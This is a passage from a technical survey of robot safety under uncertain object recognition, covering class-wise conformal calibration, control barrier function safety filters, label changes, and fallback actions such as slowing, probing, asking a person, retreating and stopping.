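Ding and colleagues found that coverage varied widely between classes. They calibrated a classifier for a 90% target with 50,000 images from a large public collection. Average coverage was 89.8%, but the sets contained the correct label for 99.2% of flamingos and only 50.8% of water jugs.

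In class-wise calibration, the engineer calculates each class's threshold using only examples of that class. The guarantee and the data requirement then apply to each class separately, so 99% coverage of aerosol cans requires at least 99 calibration photographs of them, and 99.9% requires at least 999. If the method treats whole environments as calibration cases, it needs that many environments containing cans.

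Even with the minimum number of examples, a class's true coverage can still fall below the target. Ding and colleagues calculate that with 10 examples and a 90% target, true coverage has a 10.7% chance of being below 80%. By the same formula, with 99 photographs of cans and a 99% target, true coverage has a 37% chance of being below 99% and a 5% chance of being below 97%.

A class with less data than the minimum gets an infinite threshold, so it appears in every set. This is safe when the class is aerosol cans, but the robot would have to treat every mug near the hob as a possible can. If hundreds of classes lack data, the sets become too large to be useful.

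Several methods try to get by with less data:

- Clustering combines classes with similar error scores and calculates one threshold for each group. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) reports that this gives better coverage of individual classes than the other two methods when examples are scarce. But classes with too few examples to group get the ordinary threshold for all data, so a rare hazard may gain nothing.
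- Interpolation sets each threshold between the ordinary one and the class-wise one. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* proves only that a 90% target then gives at least 80% average coverage, although the results in its experiments were close to 90%.
- Weighting divides each label's probability by how common the class is and multiplies the result by a number for its importance. Suppose half of all objects are mugs and 1% are cans, and an image gets 60% for mug and 3% for can. With equal importance, the values are 1.2 and 3, so "can" enters the set before "mug". The average guarantee still holds, but there is none for cans alone.

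Weighting is the only one of these methods that lets an engineer favour a class because it is dangerous. The engineer can combine it with a rule that, near a heat source, keeps "aerosol can" in the set until the robot has enough evidence to exclude it.

None of these methods can calibrate the unknown class directly, because it has no examples. Engineers can use classes left out of training as stand-ins, as in tests of novelty detectors. A threshold set from 99 such objects gives 99% coverage for new objects drawn from the same mixture of stand-ins, but no guarantee for an object that resembles none of them, such as a camping-gas cartridge.

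## Enforcing the safety margin in the controller

Even if a planner chooses a path that stays 1.5 metres from a person, the robot may come too close if the person moves or the map changes after planning. The safety filter is the last check before the motors. It recalculates the limits many times a second and changes any command that would break them, usually with a control barrier function.

### A speed limit that depends on distance

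In the simplest case, a robot drives straight towards a stationary object. If d is the distance to the object and c is the clearance, the barrier function is

h = d − c

This is positive outside the clearance, zero at its edge and negative inside it. The safe set contains every position where h is at least zero. To keep the robot in that set, the filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

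Here dh/dt is the rate of change of h, and the gain α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. A robot approaching at speed v shortens the distance by v every second, so dh/dt is −v, and the condition becomes

v ≤ α × h

With a gain of 1 per second, a robot 2 metres from an object may therefore approach at up to 1 m/s if the clearance is 1 metre, but only 0.5 m/s if the clearance is 1.5 metres. The limit falls as the robot gets closer. If the robot always drives at the limit, h shrinks to 37% of its value each second and never reaches zero.

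If the planner requests 0.8 m/s, the filter leaves the command unchanged for the smaller clearance and cuts it to 0.5 m/s for the larger one. When the robot can also move sideways, the filter limits only the part of its velocity that points towards the object, so it can steer the robot around the object instead of slowing it down. In each update, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the planner's.

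A higher gain lets the robot approach faster but requires harder braking. A robot that follows the limit must slow down at α × v, the gain times its speed. With a gain of 1 and a speed of 1 m/s, the robot is 1 metre from the edge of the clearance and must brake at 1 m/s². If it can brake at only 0.4 m/s², it needs 1.25 metres to stop, so it will cross the edge even though the formula is correct. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (Kim, Fradi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a backup manoeuvre, such as braking, that the engineer specifies in advance. The filter simulates the manoeuvre from the robot's current state and allows only commands that keep the manoeuvre possible.

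### When the label changes

The speed limit above assumes a fixed clearance, but a clearance that depends on the object's label can change between two camera frames. Suppose the robot is 1.4 metres from an object labelled "tree", with a clearance of 1 metre. Then h is 0.4, and the robot may approach at up to 0.4 m/s. If the label changes to "person", with a clearance of 1.5 metres, h drops to −0.1. The robot is now outside its safe set even though it hasn't moved, and the safety guarantee covers only robots that start inside that set.

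The same formula now gives a limit of −0.1 m/s, so the robot has to back away at 0.1 m/s or faster. A robot moving forward at 0.4 m/s can't do that at once. Even if it brakes at 1 m/s², it travels another 8 centimetres before it stops. If a wall behind the robot is already at its minimum clearance, no command meets both conditions. Engineers often add a slack variable, which lets the optimiser break a condition at a high penalty, so the filter always returns a command.

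Clearances from prediction sets, such as those of Wang and colleagues, can jump in the same way when a label with a larger margin enters the set.

One remedy is to start with the largest plausible clearance and reduce it slowly. The robot keeps 1.5 metres away until it has ruled out "person", then lowers the clearance to 1 metre. Lowering the clearance can't put the robot outside the safe set, because it only raises h. Doing so slowly also limits how far inside the required clearance the robot can be if the label switches back. At 10 centimetres per second, the change takes 5 seconds, so if "person" returns after 1 second, the clearance is still 1.4 metres and the robot is at most 10 centimetres too close. The drawback is delay, because the robot can't use a path that passes within 1.5 metres of the tree until the classifier has settled.

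This doesn't help if the classifier confidently rules out "person" and is wrong. The robot then needs a way to recover. One option is to raise the clearance gradually. If it grows at a rate r, the speed limit becomes

v ≤ α × h − r

Raising the clearance from 1 to 1.5 metres over 5 seconds gives an r of 0.1 m/s. At 1.4 metres, the robot may at first approach at 0.3 m/s but must back away later. The barrier function never becomes negative as long as the robot can retreat at 0.1 m/s. However, satisfying the formula does not make the person safer, and the robot may spend several seconds inside the clearance that a person requires.

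A second option is to accept that h is negative and set a deadline for returning to the safe set. *Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking* (2026) varies the barrier condition over time so that the robot returns at a chosen moment. To regain 10 centimetres in 2 seconds, for example, the robot must retreat at an average of 5 centimetres per second. Some earlier methods also guarantee a return within a limited time, but their commands can switch rapidly back and forth near the edge of the safe set. *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (2024) instead lets the engineer set an extra safety margin and a recovery speed, which have to suit the robot's physical limits.

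The robot can also prepare for a change in an object's label by checking that it has room to back away before it comes within 1.5 metres of anything that might be a person. Kim and colleagues' filter makes a similar check, but for predicted movements of objects instead of label changes.

### Changing the caution instead of the clearance

The controller can also avoid the jump by keeping the clearance fixed and letting the label affect only the gain. Suppose the clearance is 1 metre for everything, and the gain is 1 for a tree and 0.5 for a person. A robot 1.4 metres away may then approach a tree at up to 0.4 m/s and a person at up to 0.2 m/s. If the label changes from "tree" to "person", the speed limit halves, but h stays at 0.4 and the robot remains in its safe set.

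*Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) presents a system called AlphaAdj. A vision-language model uses the camera image to rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly the robot should yield to what is ahead. A higher rating lowers the controller's gain, making the robot more cautious. The model takes an average of 0.158 seconds to reply, but the controller updates every 0.0167 seconds, so it uses the latest rating until a new one arrives. A cap based on geometry and speed limits the gain, so a wrong or late rating can't make the robot more aggressive than the cap allows.

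When Chen and Chandra put a person and a harmless object in the same position, the robot left 0.405 metres more room for the person. In a cluttered scene with unexpected human movement, all the geometric methods they tested collided, but AlphaAdj did not. AlphaAdj's rating doesn't depend on a list of classes, so an object without a name can still get a high rating. But Chen and Chandra say the rating isn't a calibrated probability of collision, so an engineer can't use it in a risk calculation.

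A lower gain also doesn't enforce a larger clearance. It only slows the approach. If the planner keeps sending the robot towards a person, the robot goes from 2 metres to 1.1 metres in 2.3 seconds with a gain of 1 and in 4.6 seconds with a gain of 0.5. If a person needs 1.5 metres, the clearance has to be set to 1.5 metres.

*Safe-SAGE* (Yang, Bena and colleagues, 2026) also separates the boundary from the degree of caution, using mathematics from *Risk-Aware Safety Filters with Poisson Safety Functions and Laplace Guidance Fields* (Bahati, 2025). Its filter sets the barrier function to zero at the surface of every occupied region on the map, whatever its label. A second field pushes the robot away from these surfaces, with a strength of 1.7 for people and 0.5 for other objects. In one test, three walls and a person enclosed a four-legged robot, which settled 0.32 metres from the centre of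 the space, on the side away from the person. With a strength of 1.0 for everything, the robot stayed within a centimetre of the centre on average.

If this system fails to recognise a person, it applies the weaker push but still treats the person as an obstacle. Yang and colleagues point out that errors in the map itself limit the guarantee.

*CRA* extends Safe-SAGE with a risk score for each object, based on its movement, height, sharpness and heat. The strength of the push is 0.5 plus 1.2 times the score. A factor with no usable evidence gets a default risk of 0.25. If all four factors lack usable evidence, the object's score is 1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.68 and the strength is 1.32, which is closer to Safe-SAGE's value for a person than to its value for an ordinary object. This is a sensible way to treat missing evidence, although the default is a guess and the navigation tests took place only in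 simulation.

### A distance field that includes risk

In *Embedding Semantic Risk into Distance Fields and CBFs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) change the clearance. Their robot uses an ordinary colour camera without a depth sensor. One network reconstructs the 3D surfaces, and another gives every pixel a class. The software enlarges each obstacle by a margin that depends on its class, then calculates a distance field, a grid that stores the distance from each point to the nearest enlarged obstacle. The filter uses this distance as h and sets the gain according to the class of the nearest obstacle.

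To keep the labels stable, the software stores one label and a vote weight for each point on the map. A new frame that agrees with the label adds its matching confidence to the weight, and one that disagrees subtracts it. The label changes only when the weight falls below zero. If ten frames with a confidence of 0.9 have labelled a point "tree", it takes eleven such frames of "person" to change the label. At 10 frames per second, a robot moving at 0.4 m/s would travel 44 centimetres during those eleven frames. Voting therefore stops brief errors from changing the label but delays the correction of a persistent one. It also discards the class probabilities, so the filter can't widen the margin when "person" is a plausible second choice.

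The researchers tested the system on 486 simulated paths through six scanned indoor scenes. They compared it with the same filter without class margins. The system's margins were 15 centimetres for high-risk objects, 5 for medium-risk objects and zero for low-risk ones. The collision rates cover only the part of each path that both versions completed.

| Risk group | Progress to goal, plain | Progress to goal, with margins | Collisions, plain | Collisions, with margins |
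|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 67% | 53% | 14.6% | 11.6% |
| Medium | 78% | 63% | 24.8% | 22.4% |
| Low | 65% | 65% | 26.1% | 26.1% |

The margins affected only the groups they were meant for, but the robot made much less progress near those objects. The average smallest distance to a high-risk object rose only from 12.8 to 13.4 centimetres. Collisions were frequent in every group, probably because the filter can only avoid surfaces that the map shows in the right place. Both versions took about 2 milliseconds per update, compared with 149 milliseconds for an earlier method that uses a more detailed map.

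The value of the labels is hard to judge from this test. Zhang and colleagues assigned objects to risk groups by size, not by whether they were hot, sharp or alive. They also didn't try a version that gave every object the 15-centimetre margin, so the test doesn't show how much progress the class-specific margins preserve.

In the hardware trials, a person steered a small wheeled robot towards a basketball and a dog, 12 times each. On average, the filter first intervened 0.36 metres from the ball and 0.56 metres from the dog. The robot's closest approach averaged 0.14 metres for the ball and 0.41 metres for the dog. In another trial, the researchers put a basketball on a route that the robot had already mapped, and the robot drove around it. The ball, which they call an "unseen" obstacle, was new only to the map, so this trial doesn't test an object from an unknown class.

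An object of unknown class could be missing from the distance field altogether. The software keeps a list of classes that count as obstacles and copies only surfaces with those labels into the field. This removes the floor, which would otherwise block the robot everywhere. But the network has to give every pixel one of its known classes. If it labels a flat grey box "floor", the software leaves the box out, and the filter calculates the distance to the next obstacle behind it. If that obstacle is 3 metres away, a filter with a gain of 1 lets the robot drive straight at the box at almost 3 m/s.

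A list of safe surfaces, like the one Ravichandran and colleagues use, would keep the robot off an unlabelled box but not off a box mislabelled "floor". With either kind of list, the robot still needs a check that ignores labels.

### Weighting the clearance

Mollaei Khass, Cosse and Motee (2026), in *SemSafe-3DGS*, propose a filter that takes doubtful labels into account. The map consists of many thousands of small, blurred ellipsoids, or blobs. For each blob, the filter estimates a cautious distance D by averaging the lowest part of the range of possible distances, which is conditional value at risk applied to distance. It then calculates

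ρ = κ × (D − r)

Here r is the robot's radius plus some padding, and κ is a positive weight. Dangerous objects and objects with uncertain labels get a smaller κ, which makes them count as closer than they are.

For a single obstacle, this has no effect if the gain is linear. The barrier function is κ × (D − r), and an approach at speed v lowers it at a rate of κ × v. The condition is then

κ × v ≤ α × κ × (D − r)

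The weight cancels because it appears on both sides. It doesn't move the edge of the safe set either, because κ × (D − r) is zero at the same distance for any positive κ. The controller therefore treats a lone person with a weight of 0.5 the same as a lone box with a weight of 1.

The weight matters only because the filter combines all the blobs into one barrier function:

h = −(1/β) × log Σ exp(−β × ρ)

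This is a smooth version of the minimum. It never exceeds the smallest ρ, and it gets closer to that value as β increases. The table shows what happens when the robot drives straight towards objects that are each 1 metre beyond its padded radius, with a gain of 1 and an illustrative β of 5. Each object counts as one blob.

| Objects ahead | Speed limit |
|---|---|
| One person, weight 1 or 0.5 | 1.00 m/s |
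| Person and box, both with weight 1 | 0.86 m/s |
| Person with weight 0.5, box with weight 1 | 0.90 m/s |
| Person and box, both with weight 0.5 | 0.72 m/s |

In the third row, giving the person a smaller weight lets the robot approach slightly faster than in the second, because the person now dominates the combined value and the box adds less to the caution. A smaller weight makes the robot more cautious, as intended, when many blobs share it, as they do on the surface of one object. If M blobs are equally far away, the filter adds an extra clearance of log(M) / (β × κ). For ten blobs, this is 0.46 metres at a weight of 1 and 0.92 metres at a weight of 0.5. However, the extra clearance also grows when the mapping software divides the same object into more blobs, even though the danger is unchanged. An engineer who wants a person to have 1.5 metres of clearance should subtract that distance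 directly instead of relying on the weight.

Most of the published results concern the geometric part of the filter. Across four mapped scenes, the filter kept the robot safe in 98.75% of runs when D averaged the lowest 10% of distances, and in 99.25% when it averaged the lowest 25%. The comparison method reached 99.5% but took about 81 milliseconds per update, while the new filter took 2.7 and 1.6 milliseconds in those two settings. On a real car-like robot, the barrier function stayed positive throughout a 38-second run.

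In a separate simulation, adding the semantic weights changed the robot's path near objects that the researchers had marked as critical. The labels came from the dataset's annotations, and any blob that matched no annotated object became "unknown". The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the smaller weight protects anyone when a classifier is wrong or unsure. Zhang and colleagues did use a real classifier, but they didn't measure how its mistakes affected safety, and they left uncertainty about perception to future work.

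### An unknown number of objects

A different kind of barrier function keeps the uncertainty instead of reducing it to one estimate. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, consider a robot that doesn't know how many moving objects surround it or exactly where they are. The software represents this uncertainty with thousands of weighted particles, each a possible position and velocity of an object. The weights of the particles in an area add up to the expected number of objects there.

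In the model, the probability that no objects are inside the robot's safety distance is exp(−Λ), where Λ is the expected number of objects inside it. A risk limit of 5% requires this probability to be at least 0.95, so Λ can be at most 0.051. If 3,000 particles represent four objects, each particle counts as 0.0013 objects, and up to 38 particles may lie inside the safety distance. The filter keeps the rest outside it, using a smooth minimum like the one in SemSafe-3DGS.

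This guarantee holds while the filter predicts movement between sensor readings. A new reading can create particles close to the robot, for example when an object comes out from behind a wall, and the barrier function then jumps much as it does when a label changes. Han and colleagues therefore use a stricter limit than they need. At 1%, only 7 particles may be inside the safety distance, which leaves room for 31 more before the robot breaks the 5% limit. After a jump, the robot has to return to the stricter limit before the next reading, but the filter doesn't enforce this.

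In one simulation, the robot had to keep four moving objects in view. With a 1% limit, it kept all four in view in all 100 runs. With a 20% limit, it lost at least one in 5 runs. When the researchers reduced each group of particles to its average position, the robot failed in 49 runs. When they kept only the particle with the highest weight, it failed in 31. Discarding the less likely positions made the robot fail more often, and discarding the less likely labels can also lead to failures.

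In three simulated tests of obstacle avoidance, the robot collided in at most 1% of runs with the new filter, compared with 19%, 24% and 64% with a filter that used only current positions. Much of this improvement probably comes from predicting movement, which the other filter didn't do. In the first two tests, the robot took longer to reach the goal with the new filter, about 4.5 seconds compared with 3.5 in one and 4.1 compared with 2.4 in the other. In a test tank, an underwater robot with sonar avoided both fixed wooden bars and another moving robot.

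This system has no object classes and uses the same safety distance for every object. An engineer could extend it by weighting each particle by the probability that its object needs more room. An object known to be 1.2 metres away, with a 5% chance of being a person and a 95% chance of being a tree, would then count as 0.05 objects inside the required clearance. This is just within the 5% limit, and at 6% the robot would have to move away. Han and colleagues did not test this extension.

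### Avoiding every solid object

The strongest protection against a wrong label is a layer of the filter that doesn't use labels and keeps the robot a fixed distance from every solid surface the sensors detect. *Control Barrier Corridors* (2026) shows that a filter can build its barriers directly from laser scanner points, or from the occupied and unobserved cells of a map. The two approaches almost always give the same safe area, except where one object hides another.

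An engineer can combine this layer with class-based clearances by giving the filter two conditions and applying the stricter one. Suppose the geometric clearance is 0.3 metres and the gain is 1. If the network labels a box 1 metre away "floor", the class-based condition doesn't restrict the robot, but the geometric one limits it to 0.7 m/s and stops it 0.3 metres from the box. Labels can then make the robot more cautious but never less cautious than the geometric condition requires. The slack variable should apply only to the class-based condition, so that after a label changes from "tree" to "person", the robot may temporarily break the larger clearance but not the smaller one.

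The geometric layer has to get its data from the depth sensor, not the object detector. Otherwise, one missed object can make both conditions fail, as in the filter of Brunke and colleagues. The layer also has to remove the floor from the depth data without using labels, usually by height. If it ignores everything lower than 3 centimetres, it will miss a knife lying flat.

In a simulation for *CRA*, a robot using Safe-SAGE drove into a shallow hole because the hole wasn't an obstacle above the floor. The *CRA* version went around it, but only after the researchers had tilted the laser scanner down by 17 degrees. The geometric layer can also miss clear glass.

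Other hazards start outside the robot's path and move into it later. Kim and colleagues simulated loose ceiling fixtures and unstable stacks that fell into a robot's path. A filter with a backup manoeuvre kept the robot safe in 43.3% of runs when it used only the current geometry, and in 99.3% when a vision-language model also predicted how the objects would move. The method covers only objects on a list fixed in advance, and it assumes that the robot doesn't cause the movement.

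A fixed clearance also does not account for heat or fragility. Thirty centimetres may be enough for a mug but too little for an open flame, and a hot hob plate level with the worktop has no raised surface to avoid. An arm can hold an aerosol can over a burner while keeping its gripper well away from every obstacle. The robot needs hazard attributes and rules about what it is carrying to prevent that.

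Contact tasks are the clearest exception, because a robot can't pick up an object while staying 30 centimetres away from it. Even with the clearance set to zero, the speed limit falls as the gripper approaches (with a gain of 1, it is 5 centimetres per second at 5 centimetres), so the gripper never quite reaches the object. The engineer has to exempt the target from the geometric layer and limit speed and force instead. A safe force depends on what the object is, since a grip that suits a steel can may crush a paper cup. The robot therefore loses the geometric layer's protection when a wrong label can do the most damage.

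## What the robot does while the object stays unidentified

A safety filter keeps the robot at a distance from an object but doesn't determine what the robot should do next. While the object could still be a mug, a bottle, a can or something else, the robot needs a fallback. It can slow down, look from another angle, touch the object gently, ask a person, retreat or stop. These options are listed roughly from least to most time and work lost, but they aren't ranked by safety, because each relies on conditions that may not hold.

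### Slowing down

Slowing down shortens both a robot's braking distance and the distance it travels while its software is working. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, so a robot that needs 8 centimetres to stop from 0.4 m/s needs only 2 from 0.2 m/s. During one of CORE's replies, the robot travels 40 centimetres at 0.1 m/s, compared with 1.4 metres at top speed. Tsai and colleagues point out that the relevant delay runs from the change in the scene to the change in the robot's motion, and includes movements the robot has already committed to.

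Slowing down works only if the extra time does no harm. If an arm carries an aerosol can slowly past a lit burner, the burner heats the can for longer. The extra camera frames show nearly the same view, so they add little evidence about what the object is. If the robot learns nothing new before it finishes the task, it will still put the can on the hob, but later.

### What another look is worth

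A view from a different angle can provide new evidence, but the robot has to spend time and energy to get it. The value of a look is the expected fall in loss minus the cost of looking:

V = min R(a) − Σ P(o) × min R(a | o) − c

Here min R(a) is the risk of the best action now, o is a possible result of the look, P(o) is its probability, min R(a | o) is the risk of the best action after that result, and c is the penalty for looking.

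The later estimates for the object by the hob are 82.8% mug, 12% bottle, 0.2% can and 5% unknown. With a loss of 60 for an unknown object, placing it has a risk of 6.2 and asking has a loss of 5, so the robot would ask. If a view from the other side would show a handle on three mugs in four and on nothing else, the robot would have a 62% chance of seeing a handle and placing the mug without risk, and a 38% chance of seeing none and having to ask. Looking first would therefore cut the expected loss from 5 to 1.9. If moving adds a loss of 0.5, the net reduction is 2.6. If one unknown object in five also shows a handle, the net reduction falls to about 2.1.

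Looking is useful only if some result would change the robot's action. With the first estimates, which gave the can a 3% probability, the robot would ask after finding a nozzle. It would also ask after finding none, because placing the object would still have a risk of 6.2. Checking for a nozzle would therefore only delay the question.

Hollinger, Mitra and Sukhatme (2011), in *Active Classification*, studied the same trade-off for underwater vehicles that inspect ships for explosives. A device on a hull is easier to recognise in a sonar image from the side than from above. They defined the task as finding the series of views that takes the least effort and brings the expected loss below a chosen threshold. The number of possible routes grows too fast to check them all, so their software picks the next view by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the object's class.

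One test used recorded sonar images of an explosive device on a hull. With the images ordered by expected information, the software needed 8 views to identify 15 pixels of the device correctly, compared with 38 views in random order. The test reordered existing images instead of steering a vehicle, and it measured correctly identified pixels, not correct decisions about whether an explosive was present. One image that the software had ranked as uninformative showed the device fairly clearly.

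Hollinger and colleagues also compared taking views in a fixed order with choosing each view based on earlier results. In the case they constructed that most favours adapting, an adaptive robot rules out half of the remaining classes with each view, so it can identify one of 16 classes in 4 views, while a fixed order needs 15. With only two classes, adapting brought little or no benefit.

Their experiments treated all mistakes as equally bad, but at the hob some are worse than others. A view that separates mugs from plastic bottles may give more information than one that separates mugs from aerosol cans, although the second prevents far more harm. When losses are unequal, an engineer should use the formula for V directly. The method also assumes that the object belongs to one of the listed classes. Without an unknown class, more views of a candle in a tin may only make the robot more confident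 in a wrong label. The conformal planner of Sundarsingh and colleagues, which explores when it finds no safe route, has the same limitation.

### Touching the object

A robot cannot see from any angle how much a closed container weighs or how well a gripper will hold it, but it can find out with a probing action, such as a light push or a short lift.

Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025), in *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty*, simulated one robot arm passing a box of unknown mass and friction to another. Their filter simulates the whole movement once with the most likely values and finds the moments when the grip or the motors come closest to failing. It then simulates only those moments again, with 2,304 combinations of mass and friction. Each combination gets a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means the box is about to slip or a motor is at its limit.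 The filter averages these scores, weighted by the probability of each combination, and rejects the plan if any average reaches 0.75.

| Critical moment | Average score before probing | After probing |
|---|---|---|
| Grip closest to slipping | 0.733 | 0.319 |
| Motors closest to their limit | 0.781 | 0.367 |

The filter would have rejected the plan before the probe and accepted it afterwards, but the simulated arms never carried out a probe. Johansson and colleagues imitated its effect by entering a narrower range of masses and friction values. They also moved the most likely values to a lighter, less slippery box, so the scores fell both because the box's properties were less uncertain and because the assumed box was easier to hold. A probe that revealed a heavy, slippery box could have raised the scores.

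An average can also hide a serious risk. If the box has a 30% chance of slipping, which scores 1, and otherwise scores 0.2, the average is 0.44 and the plan passes. The motor formula is also worth checking before reusing the method, because it takes the lowest load among the motors, while the text describes a score that reaches 1 when any motor is at its limit.

Johansson and colleagues had no fallback for rejected plans and assumed that a safe probing action exists. That assumption may be false for an unidentified object. A push could tip a can into a flame, topple a stack or bring a metal gripper into contact with a live wire. A squeeze could crush something fragile or hurt an animal. Tsai and colleagues describe a lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher, so a robot would pull the pitcher off the table just by moving the lamp. They also note that a poisonous or allergenic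 object can contaminate the gripper, which the robot must then clean before it handles anything else.

An engineer should give probing its own row in the loss matrix. Suppose the object has a 3% chance of being an aerosol can, a push has a 1 in 200 chance of tipping it onto the hot plate, and the loss if a can lands there is 1,000. The possibility of a can adds 0.03 × 0.005 × 1,000 = 0.15 to the expected loss of probing, much less than the loss of 5 for asking. If the object stands at the edge of the hob and the chance of tipping it is 1 in 5, that possibility adds 6, and the robot should ask without touching the object. Even a harmless probe may not show whether the object is a can, because a full mug and a full can may weigh the same.

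### Asking when more than one option remains

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used prediction sets to decide when a robot should ask. Their method, KnowNo, was the starting point for much of the later work. One of their examples is the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave" when a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter. KnowNo works in four steps:

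1. A language model reads a text description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible next actions. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
2. The language model gives each option a probability.
3. The software keeps every option above a threshold, which it has set by conformal prediction from 400 example scenarios.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

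For multi-step tasks, the software calibrates on whole tasks and scores each task by the correct step it was least confident in. The comparison method in the table builds its sets from raw probabilities, like the one tested against the conformal planner. Ren and colleagues adjusted the comparison method's target so that both methods planned correctly about equally often.

| Robot and method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Asked for help |
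|---|---|---|---|
| Arm sorting toy food, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| The same, comparison method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| The same, never asking | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Mobile robot in a kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| The same, comparison method | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| The same, never asking | 62% | 51% | Never |

Asking nearly doubled the sorting arm's success rate, but the arm needed help in almost every trial to reach a target of only 75%. In the kitchen, where the target was 85%, the robot planned correctly more often than it completed the task because of physical failures, such as dropping an object, which the guarantee doesn't cover. With KnowNo, a weaker language model mainly leads to more questions. GPT-3.5 still met the kitchen target in a test without the robot, but it needed help in 86% of cases.

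The guarantee also assumes that the text description of the objects and the person's answers are correct. If the detector labels the metal bowl "plastic", the language model may output only one sensible option, and the robot will microwave the bowl without asking. KnowNo therefore handles uncertainty about what the user wants much better than uncertainty about what an object is. It also counts options without weighing their losses, as CATWAY does.

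Later methods mostly aim to have the robot ask fewer or better-timed questions. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes Introspective Planning, which improves the language model's reasoning before calibration, and another method that trains the model to produce smaller prediction sets. The paper's own method is for models that turn images and instructions directly into motor commands. It sets the threshold for asking by running complete tasks and checking whether they succeed, because an uncertain movement early on can affect everything after it.

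Conformal prediction may not suit such models without changes. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that exchangeability is less plausible when a system makes decisions in sequence. *INSIGHT* (2025) found conformal prediction useful mainly as a baseline. Its most reliable method trained a network on labelled examples to recognise when the robot needs help, based on how uncertainty changes over time.

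### Deferring in unfamiliar situations

KnowNo needs example scenarios that resemble the ones the robot will meet. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents a theoretical agent meant to avoid disasters that its designers never thought to describe. The agent assumes the worst and can hand any decision to a mentor, such as a person.

The agent has a large collection of world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that follow from its actions. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It scores each plan by the lowest reward that any of these models predicts for it, and picks the plan with the highest score. To decide whether to defer, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and uses them to calculate the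 reward the mentor would get. If that reward exceeds the score of the agent's plan by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if every plan scores zero.

The safety result depends on the collection containing a certain model for each event that has never happened. This model matches the real world until the event occurs, then predicts zero reward forever. No past observation can count against it. If β is high enough, the model stays among those the agent considers, so any plan that causes the event has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent will choose another plan or defer. Putting a sealed cylinder on a hob would be such an event for a robot that has never done it.

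Cohen and Hutter proved that the chance of the agent causing such an event for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the probability the agent initially assigns to the true world-model, and c × w is the probability it assigns to the version in which the event ends all reward. If w is 1% and c is 0.001, limiting the risk to 1% requires a β of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter also proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring approaches zero.

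These results rest on the strong assumption that the true world is in the agent's collection, and the calculation is impossible in practice unless the collection is very simple. The results on performance and deferring hold only in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes. The agent also doesn't prevent the mentor from causing a disaster. In a forum post named after the paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), Cohen said it wasn't clear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust. Rohin Shah commented under the post that such an agent may end up always deferring.

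Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) that, in general, a learning system either keeps asking its mentor for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It can ask less and less often only if it can learn the mentor's way of deciding. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the result about asking less often to systems that must also do their task well, provided that what the mentor shows in one situation carries over to similar ones. A household robot meets this condition when an answer about one aerosol also applies to the next, but not when two objects look alike and only one is pressurised.

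### When asking doesn't help

The robot should move to a safe position before it asks the user what an object is, because the danger may grow while it waits for an answer. For example, if the robot is holding a can over a lit burner and the user is in the garden, the can heats up until someone answers.

Too many questions can also make people stop answering, or approve requests without looking. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) describes a robot that estimates how likely a person is to help. In one run, two refusals in a row lowered the estimate to 5%. The robot then explained that it couldn't use scissors, the person agreed to the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80%. When the estimate is low, the robot does more of the work itself. Working without help is reasonable for cutting paper, but if a robot asks whether an object is an aerosol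 can and gets no answer, it should keep the object off the hob.

The person may not know the answer either. Someone looking at an unlabelled cylinder through the robot's camera has much the same evidence as the classifier. If the chance of a can is 3% and the person mistakes half of all cans for mugs, the same calculation as before gives asking an expected loss of 20 instead of 5. If the person can answer "I don't know", the robot can put the object somewhere safe instead of acting on a guess. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a method that accounts for this problem in exploringratory robots by learning whether help is likely to improve progress and how expert the operator is.

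Cohen and Hutter mention another risk in systems that rely on a person to step in. People who avoid a dangerous series of actions in their own work may not recognise it when a machine starts it. A cook who would never heat a sealed tin may approve a robot's request, "Put the metal cylinder on the hob?" The robot can ask a better question by naming the possible hazard: "This may be a pressurised can. Is it safe to heat?"

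### Retreating

A robot can back away from a possible hazard without knowing what the object is, but it needs a clear path and sensors that cover that path. Many robots sense less behind them than in front, so a robot backing away from an unidentified box can hit a child it hasn't detected.

Moving away from an unidentified object protects the robot more than anyone else. If the robot has left a plastic container on a hot plate and drives away, the people in the home are still in danger. Withdrawing an arm can also drag along anything caught on it. Before retreating, the robot has to release or put down what it is holding and check that nothing it started will become dangerous.

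### Stopping

Stopping is the obvious last resort because it prevents the robot from adding new movement. Whether it is safe depends on what the robot is carrying, which processes are under way and what everything else is doing. Tsai and colleagues argue that a robot that abandons a task may still be holding a filled container or be responsible for a process it has started. Freezing can also make a robot lose its balance. They argue mainly from thought experiments, although a real robot arm did spill its water when it stopped quickly.

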